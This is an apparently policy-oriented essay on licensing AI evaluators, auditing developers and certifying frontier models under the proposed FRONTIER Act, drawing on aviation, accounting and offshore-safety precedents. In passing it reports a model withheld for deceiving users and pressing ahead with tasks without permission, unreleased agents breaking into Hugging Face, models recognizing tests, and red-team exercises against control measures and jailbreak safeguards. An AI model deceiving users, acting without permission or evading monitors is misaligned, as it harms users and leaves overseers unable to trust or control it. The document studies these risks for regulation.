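The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX describes how bad news failed to reach the FAA when Boeing employees represented the agency in safety reviews. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react when the new flight control software misfired, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a reaction within about four seconds. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, and the committee found that none of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal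 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered reported potential undue pressure. FAA managers were also part of the problem, since they decided how much of the review to delegate.

Congress kept the system but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees whom a large manufacturer puts forward, and must give them an FAA adviser they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with their work face civil penalties. The agency can't delegate its findings on a critical system until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. An expert panel set up by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing employees in these roles could still suffer retaliation.

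Safety staff at an AI developer are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives because they have no official role. The Example developer's engineers would write the risk assessments for its new model, and a manager with a launch date to meet could press them to soften the wording. Congress could make interfering with them an offense and allow them to send test results directly to the agency.

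### What Congress did after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved years of misleading accounts. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Companies still pay their own auditors, but independent directors, rather than the managers whose work is being audited, now hire them. Auditors also may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

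The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Audit firms must register with the board, which inspects the largest firms every year, reviews some of their audits and can impose penalties. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Those figures overstate the problem somewhat, because inspectors look for risky audits, but they are still high after two decades of inspection, so an AI agency should plan to inspect its evaluators permanently.

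Firms can also target inspectors for confidential information. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, paid $50 million in 2019 partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the information came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired.

### Licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly auditor of a large developer checks only whether the company followed its own safety plan, while the licensed evaluator of a very large developer judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough.

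Under the US House of Representatives text, an auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who know the safety of frontier models, but not a license. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so a developer might be able to buy consulting from its auditor, as Enron did. Adding a sentence from Sarbanes–Oxley would close this gap.

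An organization that wants a license to assess the largest developers must submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will recommend corrections and check on them, its subcontractors, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, and must write conflict-of-interest rules that require evaluators to report their sources of funding. Expert panels can advise on licenses.

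A licensed evaluator must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes to a finished report before officials see it. If the evaluator learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

The Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's license if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives evaluators a reason to look for weaknesses. Fathom thinks the combination of competing evaluators and revocable licenses will let testing methods improve faster than any test written into law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol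 Releases.

Revocation works only if somebody discovers the evaluator's mistake. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, which resembles Gujarat's repeat measurements. A regulator should have a different evaluator do this for a random sample of reports every year. Congress should require these checks, since an office short of money would probably skip them.

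Three other parts of the scheme need work:

- The ban on tying pay to results covers the auditors but not the licensed evaluators, who matter more. The Under Secretary could probably add it by rule.
- A very large developer has to hire an evaluator only within a year of the first license going to a body with room for a client. An administration that licensed nobody could postpone the duty forever.
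- Licensed evaluators are immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some immunity few evaluators could get insurance, but this version also protects one that was merely careless.

The second problem could arise even under a friendly administration. The Under Secretary must find every element of an applicant's plan adequate to "ensure" that the models the applicant assesses are safe enough. No evaluator can ensure that, because evaluators only recommend changes and developers decide whether to make them. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the first license followed a year later, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire an evaluator.

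The June draft required a licensed evaluator of every large developer, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the Example developer would have needed one too.

### Other plans for choosing evaluators

Trahan's revisions would reportedly guarantee evaluators access to models, have the government assign evaluators to developers, and require evaluators to recommend corrections. The July bill already gives licensed evaluators access on request and expects recommendations in their reports, so the main change is government assignment. The full text will need to specify who pays. If the developer still pays the evaluator directly, it can dispute invoices and hint at offering the evaluator other work. Having developers pay a fixed fee into a common fund would prevent that.

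Letting an official assign evaluators also gives that official some power. An Under Secretary could send a harsh evaluator to a company the president dislikes and a lenient one to the company of the president's friend. A public lottery among evaluators with no conflict of interest would protect against this and against developers seeking out lenient evaluators.

CNA reports that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. In the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the evaluator concludes that such a risk exists. This is better because an evaluator that finds a danger in the second week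 of a three-month assessment should not wait until the end to report it.

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls it a conflict of interest for developers to pay their evaluators. It is, and a flat fee doesn't remove the conflict, because the evaluator still wants to be hired again next year. Accounting has the same conflict, but since 2002 inspectors have rechecked auditors' files. If Commerce registered evaluators without inspecting their work, it would learn little more than their names.

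Anthropic has also gone beyond its own draft. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to taking them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Somebody who sits with the engineers every day can see how a company behaves when it isn't preparing for a test. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who work at each plant. The commission moves them after several years so that they don't grow too friendly with the staff. Those inspectors work for the government, though, and a utility can't send them away. An AI company can withdraw from a voluntary pledge after the first embarrassing report, so Congress should write the evaluators' right to stay into law.

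Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, much like Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. A certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm its model caused. That would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified, but also to seek out the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would require developers to hire an auditor, but Illinois will require this from 2028.

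### What a tester needs to see

An evaluator that can only send prompts to a model and read the answers will miss a good deal, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They also argue that companies could give evaluators much more access without leaking secrets if the work took place on site or through secure connections.

| Access | What it helps to find out | Reasonable limit |
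|---|---|---|
| The version customers will get | How the product behaves | None before release beyond confidentiality |
| A version without safeguards | What a thief or a successful jailbreaker could do | Developer's own computers, internet off |
| Permission to retrain the model | Skills that ordinary prompts don't bring out | Evaluator deletes altered copies |
| Full written reasoning and logs | Whether the model suspected a test, and what monitors missed | No customer names |
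| Training records | Whether the model saw the test questions in training | Reading on the premises |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people follow the safety plan | Confidential, with a right to report dangers |
| Several weeks and enough computation | Whether a low score reflects the model or a rushed test | Fixed dates, so that a review can't drag on |

Evaluators learn valuable information about a developer's methods even if the model's weights never leave the developer's computers. Because there are so few leading developers, a good evaluator may see OpenAI's methods in March and Anthropic's in April, and a careless remark could greatly help a rival. Accounting firms handle this by assigning separate teams to competing clients, which a 15-person evaluator can't easily do.

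Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer can be fined for denying a licensed evaluator access, and the evaluator's report must describe any material limit on what it saw. A developer may put tighter limits on its yearly auditor, including a ban on taking notes. Such a ban is hard to justify for technical work, because nobody can check thousands of test records from memory. Congress could instead let auditors keep their notes on a computer at the developer's office.

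Security rules for licensed evaluators must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and business information. The clause on auditors also lists national security and cybersecurity, which the clause on evaluators omits, apparently by mistake. A developer could probably still protect its weights as trade secrets.

Tests of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons require classified knowledge, so CAISI or the Energy Department's laboratories should run them rather than private evaluators. Private evaluators may well be better than the government at testing for hacking and deception and at assessing the quality of a company's safeguards.

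### How many evaluators there are

No federal system for licensing testing organizations exists yet. Perhaps a dozen organizations have published serious tests of frontier models, and most specialize, as METR and Apollo Research do. SecureBio covers biology, and the security company Irregular covers hacking. None obviously covers everything a license would require, but the FRONTIER Act lets an evaluator subcontract parts of an assessment if it stays responsible for the whole.

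A strict reading of the requirement that evaluators be independent "from the artificial intelligence industry" might leave almost nobody to license. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. Other evaluators depend on income from developers' contracts, and some charities that pay for safety research depend on donors who invested early in AI companies. The Under Secretary will have to decide which of these ties the requirement allows.

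Testing and audits might take roughly 60 person-years of work annually. Suppose a full assessment takes 12 people three months, or three person-years. Two assessments a year for each of the five largest developers would take 30 person-years. Yearly audits of 15 companies, at one person-year each, would add 15. If the five largest developers each make six major releases a year, and each release needs six people for a month, that would add another 15.

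Sixty people at $500,000 each would cost $30 million a year, which is three times CAISI's budget but easily affordable for the developers. Timing is a harder problem than cost, because a 20-person evaluator could handle 40 releases a year if they arrived evenly but only three at once, and developers tend to release models within days of each other. The evaluators would also hire from the same small group of specialists as the companies they test.

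The government doesn't look ready to test the models itself, given the turnover at CAISI, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that a new office in Commerce would bring little improvement. For the next few years, it seems most practical for the agency to assign and inspect private evaluators, and for government testers to handle weapons-related tests.

### Signs that the audits have stopped working

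The FRONTIER Act requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the market for evaluators, including how many there are and how independent they seem. Congress should also ask the office to publish a few numbers that would reveal problems early.

One measure is the share of reports that contain a serious criticism. If repeat tests show that 30 percent of developers' safeguards have a real fault, the chance that ten honest assessments would all find nothing is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. Ten clean reports in a row would therefore suggest that the evaluators are missing faults or not reporting them. Scores that repeatedly fall just under a danger threshold would also be suspicious, given what the Gujarat auditors did.

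Another measure is how often a developer changes evaluators soon after a bad report. A listed American company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor. The departing auditor then states whether it agrees with the company's account. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule. A developer could drop its evaluator after a harsh assessment and hire a more lenient evaluator, and the public might notice only a new name on the next report.

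The scope of an audit is harder to measure, but it matters at least as much. In the two years before the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, inspectors visited garment factories inside it. They checked things like working conditions, and one of the inspection companies later said that the strength of the building had not been part of its job. AI audits can fail in the same way. A developer that promises very little in its safety plan can pass the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit every time, because the auditor checks only whether the company kept its promises. An evaluator whose contract covered only released models could have given OpenAI a clean report in July 2026 while unreleased agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

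## Certifying a model, from application to renewal

If Congress wants AI models to be certified, an official will have to use evaluators' reports to decide whether to certify each model, and decide again when the model changes. The FRONTIER Act doesn't provide for certifying models, so a drafter would have to build the procedure from the bill's reporting duties and from existing approval procedures for dangerous products in other industries.

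Certificates make most sense for models that cross a published danger threshold. Other covered models would face only the 30-day waiting period.

| Step | In an AI proposal or law | Borrowed from | Suggested clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before training | The FRONTIER Act registers large developers, not training runs. The EU's AI Act requires notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass its threshold | Reactor builders, who usually meet the NRC before applying | Before training starts |
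| Filing | The FRONTIER Act requires a public report by the day of release, which nobody has to approve | British offshore platforms | Day 0 |
| Completeness check | Not in the FRONTIER Act | FDA | Day 5 |
| Review | MONITOR Act, by a federal regulator; Cantwell's framework, by auditors | FDA and NRC | Days 5 to 30 |
| Decision with conditions | MONITOR Act and Jayapal's framework require federal approval | FAA, which sets operating limits for each aircraft type | Day 30 |
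| Monitoring after release | FRONTIER Act, through incident reports and six-monthly assessments of the largest developers | Reports of drug side effects | From first use |
| New certificate after a change | The FRONTIER Act requires a new report but no approval | FAA and FDA | Before the changed version goes out |
| Renewal | The FRONTIER Act requires it only for the yearly ownership statement | Offshore platforms, every five years | Every 12 months |
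| Suspension | FRONTIER Act emergency orders | FAA groundings | Any time |

The notice before training can be short. The example developer would give the planned amount of computation, the expected release date and when during training it will test for dangerous abilities. The agency wouldn't approve any of this, but it could reserve staff and assign an evaluator.

The completeness check stops a company from starting the review period with a nearly empty file. An official would confirm that every claim has some evidence behind it and that the company reported all its registered tests, without judging the quality of the evidence or tests. As with the waiting period, the agency should be able to send a file back only once without a judge's approval.

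On day 30 the agency would either certify the model, usually with conditions, or ask a judge to keep it off the market. If it did neither, the developer could go ahead without a certificate. The agency would then have to publish its reasons for not acting, so that an official friendly to the developer could not let the deadline pass without leaving a record.

### What the developer would file

The filing would probably be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are well established in Britain. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required every offshore operator to submit one and wait for the regulator to accept it. Earlier rules had mostly specified which equipment to install, so a company could comply without considering what might go wrong on its own platform.

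*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to advanced AI and describes four arguments a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, the model is trustworthy despite its abilities, or a credible AI adviser judges it safe. No regulator should accept the last argument soon.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. In the paper's example, the objective is that a model should have less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and the argument is that the model lacks the ability to do this. Experts identify the abilities that such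 an event would require, and tests then show that the model doesn't have them.

Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but no feasible number of test runs could confirm a figure as small as one in 10 million. The case depends on whether the experts picked the right abilities and whether the tests drew them out, and the figure is not evidence of either.

AISI has since worked on more detailed versions. In 2024 its researchers helped write a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. In early 2025 they sketched a safety case for a model that might try to steal its developer's data. In it, a "red team" plays the misbehaving model and tries to get past the company's controls. The argument holds only if the red team is at least as capable as the model and if the controls work as well in real use as in the exercise.

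As models improve, developers have a harder time arguing that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm. OpenAI can't make that argument about GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, which the company itself rated "critical." It would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't misuse its abilities, and the evidence for both is weaker than the evidence that a model lacks an ability.

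OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents do, limits on how often a model may recognize that it is being tested before training stops, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use or release.

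Most of these guidelines are good practices, but Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must argue for an outcome, not list the precautions a developer took. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the guidelines would be far better than current practice if OpenAI followed them all, but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

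The reviewer's job is to try to break the argument. For a claim that a model can't help with an attack, a reviewer should ask at least these questions:

- Could a dangerous model have produced the same results, for example by recognizing the tests or because the testers used too little computation?
- Could the claim be false even if all the evidence is accurate, perhaps because an attacker could combine this model with another?
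- Do safeguards that the developer counts separately share a weakness that one prompt could exploit?
- Which tests did the developer run and leave out of the argument?

### The Nimrod and the danger of advocacy

A developer writes its own safety case and wants the model approved, so the document can easily turn into advocacy. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The Ministry of Defence completed it in 2005 with the manufacturer, BAE Systems. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

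Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that the safety case should have caught the danger from fuel pipes close to a very hot air duct. He found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards it had identified "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without reading the reports.

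AI companies could make the same mistakes. A company that has sold four models without a disaster may well assume that the fifth is safe too, and its evaluator may skim a thousand-page file. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases more generally, arguing that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

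Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and said they should be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. The length matters more than the name, so an agency could limit the main argument to, say, 30 pages, with test records in an annex.

Clymer and colleagues propose a stronger remedy, in which the regulator reviews a *risk case* arguing that the system is dangerous alongside the developer's safety case. The agency could pay a second evaluator to write the risk case. Doing this for every release would be expensive, but it would be reasonable for a model that has crossed a danger threshold.

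OpenAI's guidelines call for written dissents and a list of remaining risks. Several senior managers review each case, and any of them can veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The reviewers all work for the company, but their dissents would be useful to a regulator. The statute should require developers to file the dissents unedited and should protect the people who wrote them.

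### A safety case on biological weapons

Suppose tests show that the Example developer's new model, without safeguards, could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The company can't argue that the model lacks this ability, so it argues that beginners won't be able to get this help.

| Part | What the company files |
|---|---|
| Claim | For 12 months, on the company's own service, the model won't materially raise a beginner's chance of making a biological weapon above the chance with models already on sale |
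| Evidence on bypasses | Outside experts needed 60 hours to find a universal jailbreak |
| Evidence on repairs | The company found and blocked 18 of 20 planted jailbreaks within three days |
| Evidence on beginners | In a trial with an older model, beginners came back with new questions in every week of a 12-week project |

The argument combines the three pieces of evidence. If a project takes 12 weeks and the company closes each bypass within three days, an attacker needs about 28 bypasses, or 1,680 hours of expert work. If repairs took two weeks, the attacker would need only six bypasses, or 360 hours. Clymer and several AISI researchers use a similar method in a 2025 paper to estimate how many attackers would give up, based on how much effort it takes to evade safeguards.

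The evidence on beginners is the weakest because it comes from an older model, and the new one may be able to produce a complete plan in an afternoon. If so, an attacker could find one bypass, save all the answers and never need another. The barrier would fall from 1,680 hours to 60, and fast repairs would hardly matter. The evidence on repairs is also weaker than it looks, because 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent.

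The agency could still certify the model with a condition that addresses this weakness. The company would have six months to run a trial in which beginners work only from answers saved in a single day. Until the agency accepts the results, the company could give detailed answers on virus work only to laboratories whose identity it has checked. The certificate would lapse if the company missed the deadline.

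The condition takes its form from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under this approach, a developer commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying release if those protections aren't ready. The developer and the agency need to agree on what happens if the danger arrives, but not on how soon it will.

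### Ten months of review for a 56-day release cycle

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 56 days apart in the summer of 2026. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, after a completeness check of up to 60 days. At that pace of releases, OpenAI would have five newer models ready before a ten-month review of the first one ended. If the five largest developers each made six major releases a year, the agency would have about 25 reviews in progress at once, compared with two or three if each review took 30 days.

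A slow review could also increase the danger, because companies would keep using their best models internally while they waited. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running on an unreleased model. A review as thorough as the FDA's would take too long for this industry, so a faster review would need to be supplemented by other measures.

**Certifying the company's process.** The agency could approve a developer's methods once and let it release models under them. The FDA piloted a similar approach for medical software from 2017 to 2022 with nine companies, including Apple and Fitbit, and concluded that it would need new legislation to run such a program. Process approval would suit routine updates, but it works poorly for the first model of a new generation because a company's methods may fail when the model can do something new. Approval does not guarantee safety, since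 Boeing had an approved process before the 737 MAX crashes.

**Provisional certificates.** The agency could approve a model on early evidence and require better evidence later. The FDA does this with some drugs, and has often struggled to withdraw the approvals. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on early evidence. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A provisional AI certificate should expire automatically unless the developer delivers the evidence, so that the agency doesn't have to fight the developer to withdraw it.

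**Staged release.** A developer could offer the model to a few hundred customers before everyone else. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees and outside release), with a safety review before each move. The FRONTIER Act leaves some room for this by letting a developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons delay its public report if it sends the report to the Under Secretary. Staging gives the agency evidence from real use, but a few hundred customers may never trigger a rare failure. It also doesn't help when the developer publishes the model's weights.

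**Early engagement during training.** Reviewers could follow the model from the first notice and read the company's internal safety documents as they are written. If developers adopt OpenAI's proposal, those documents will exist anyway. By day 0, the reviewers would already know the tests and would mainly need to examine the final results.

Early engagement looks like the best of the four, though it doesn't guarantee speed. The reactor company NuScale began meeting the NRC in 2008, eight years before it applied. Someone who took no part in the earlier meetings should sign the decision, to reduce the risk of capture. The agency could combine early engagement with staged release, and start the 30-day clock when the first employees get the model.

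The companies' own reviews show that a slower pace is possible. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests found that it deceived users more than GPT-6 Astra did and pushed ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI said in November that its new safety requirements slow its releases. But a company can drop such requirements when a competitor gets ahead.

### Watching the model after release

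A safety case depends on assumptions that can fail after release, so the developer should have to report on those assumptions and not just on disasters. For the model in the example, the company would report each new universal jailbreak, how long it kept working, and any sign that users were asking about weapons across many accounts. The agency could rerun a fixed set of tests on the public version every month, which would also reveal changes the company hadn't reported.

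Some certificate conditions could take effect without an order from the regulator. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run would pause if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. A certificate could similarly require the company to switch off the model's biology answers if a known bypass went unfixed for more than three days. A president's appointee couldn't quietly waive such a requirement.

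Companies will report more if they don't expect every report to lead to punishment. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation says that aviation investigators try to find out what happened and prevent it from happening again, rather than assign blame. American law supports this by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Congress could protect the AI agency's incident analyses in the same way, while leaving victims free to use the underlying records.

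When an assumption fails, the agency should have options between doing nothing and shutting the model down. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act can restrict a model for particular users, purposes or channels, or for as long as a named safeguard is missing. The agency should be able to suspend a certificate in the same limited ways. If repairs took longer than assumed, for example, it could suspend the certificate for anonymous accounts and keep it in force for hospitals and laboratories.

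To renew its certification every 12 months, the developer would update its case, and the reviewer would check whether new tools or attacks had undermined it. Companies already do part of this work. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models.

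### When a changed model needs a new certificate

Developers change their models constantly, and certifying every change would overwhelm the agency. The FRONTIER Act text from the US House of Representatives defines a *substantial modification* as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are letting users fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria.

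The definition is partly circular, since a change counts only if it makes an assessment necessary, which is what the developer is trying to find out. It also concerns how a model is deployed, not how the developer trains it. If the Example developer used more reinforcement learning to make its model much better at biology and offered it through the same service, the deployment would not have changed. The agency could argue that the result was a "new" model, which also requires a report, but the bill doesn't define "new".

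| Change | Under the FRONTIER Act's definition | Better rule for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes the weights | Substantial modification | Full new certificate, since the safeguards no longer protect anyone |
| Customers can fine-tune the model | Substantial modification | New case on every risk that depends on safeguards |
| Model can control laboratory robots | Probably substantial, as a new feature | New case on biology only |
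| Further training, same service | Unclear | New certificate if computation or test scores pass a set margin |
| Developer removes a safety filter | Unclear | New certificate if the case relied on the filter |
| Smaller, cheaper copy of the model | Unclear | Short comparison test |

The agency could base its margin for further training on Buhl and colleagues' sample case, which allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, plus additional training of up to about 10 percent of the original computation. Anything beyond that requires a new case. For a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, the limit would be about 3×10^25 additional operations. Updates should count together, or a company could stay under the limit by splitting a large update into small ones. Because a little well-chosen training can add a lot of ability, the agency also needs a trigger based on test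 scores.

Medical device law offers a way to approve routine updates in advance. Since 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. An AI developer could list the updates it expects and the tests each one must pass. The agency would conduct another review only if the developer departed from the plan or an update failed its tests.

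Certificates shouldn't pass automatically to related models. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order can extend to models that a developer later trains largely on the suspended model's outputs. That makes sense for a ban, because a danger can pass from one model to another. But safeguards may not carry over, so each related model should need its own evidence.

### What the certificate should claim

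A certificate will tempt its holder to advertise that the government has declared its model safe. The agency should certify something much narrower. For the Example developer, it might write:

> Version 1 of this model, offered through the developer's own service with the listed safeguards, met the agency's test for biological weapons on 30 June 2027. The agency did not assess other versions, other risks or release of the weights. This certificate expires on 30 June 2028.

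Alongside this text, the agency should publish the conditions, the names of the testers and any limits on their access. It should also publish the strongest argument against the decision, unless publishing it would help an attacker.

Congress could forbid developers to advertise a certified model as "government approved" or "safe" without naming the risk and the conditions. Securities law already has a similar rule for companies that sell shares to the public, which must state in the prospectus that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not approved the investment. It is illegal to suggest otherwise.

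### Whether a certificate should stop lawsuits

If an attacker used a certified model to make a weapon, the victims would probably sue the developer, which would cite its certificate in its defense. Whether that defense succeeded would depend heavily on the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a heart catheter burst, and the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of the device barred his claims, because the law on medical devices expressly displaces state requirements that differ from federal ones. The law on drugs has no such clause, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court let a musician who had lost her arm keep a jury award against a drug company, although the FDA had approved the drug's label.

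Congress should therefore address the question directly. The FRONTIER Act gives immunity only to licensed evaluators and preserves general state laws that don't target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law.

The argument for a shield is that a company that proved its case to experts shouldn't have to prove it again to a jury. A shield would also encourage developers to apply if certificates were optional, which was the idea behind California's SB 813. But a 30-day review can't find every weakness, and a company with full immunity would have little reason to fix the ones the agency missed. Immunity would also make the certificate much more valuable, so companies would press even harder for an easy test. Michigan barred most lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs in 1995 and repealed the ban in 2023.

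A better rule would let a developer show its certificate to the jury as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defense. The certificate would count only for the risk and the version it covers, so a certificate for biological weapons risk would be irrelevant in a lawsuit over an attack by the model's agents on a hospital's network. A developer that broke a condition of its certificate would be presumed negligent.

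If Congress wants to offer more, it could exempt certified developers from punitive damages, as some states do for approved drugs, provided the developers told the agency everything they knew. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court barred patients from suing a company for allegedly deceiving the FDA, because policing such fraud was the agency's job. The statute should therefore say explicitly that victims may prove in court that a developer hid evidence, even if the agency never noticed or chose not to pursue it.
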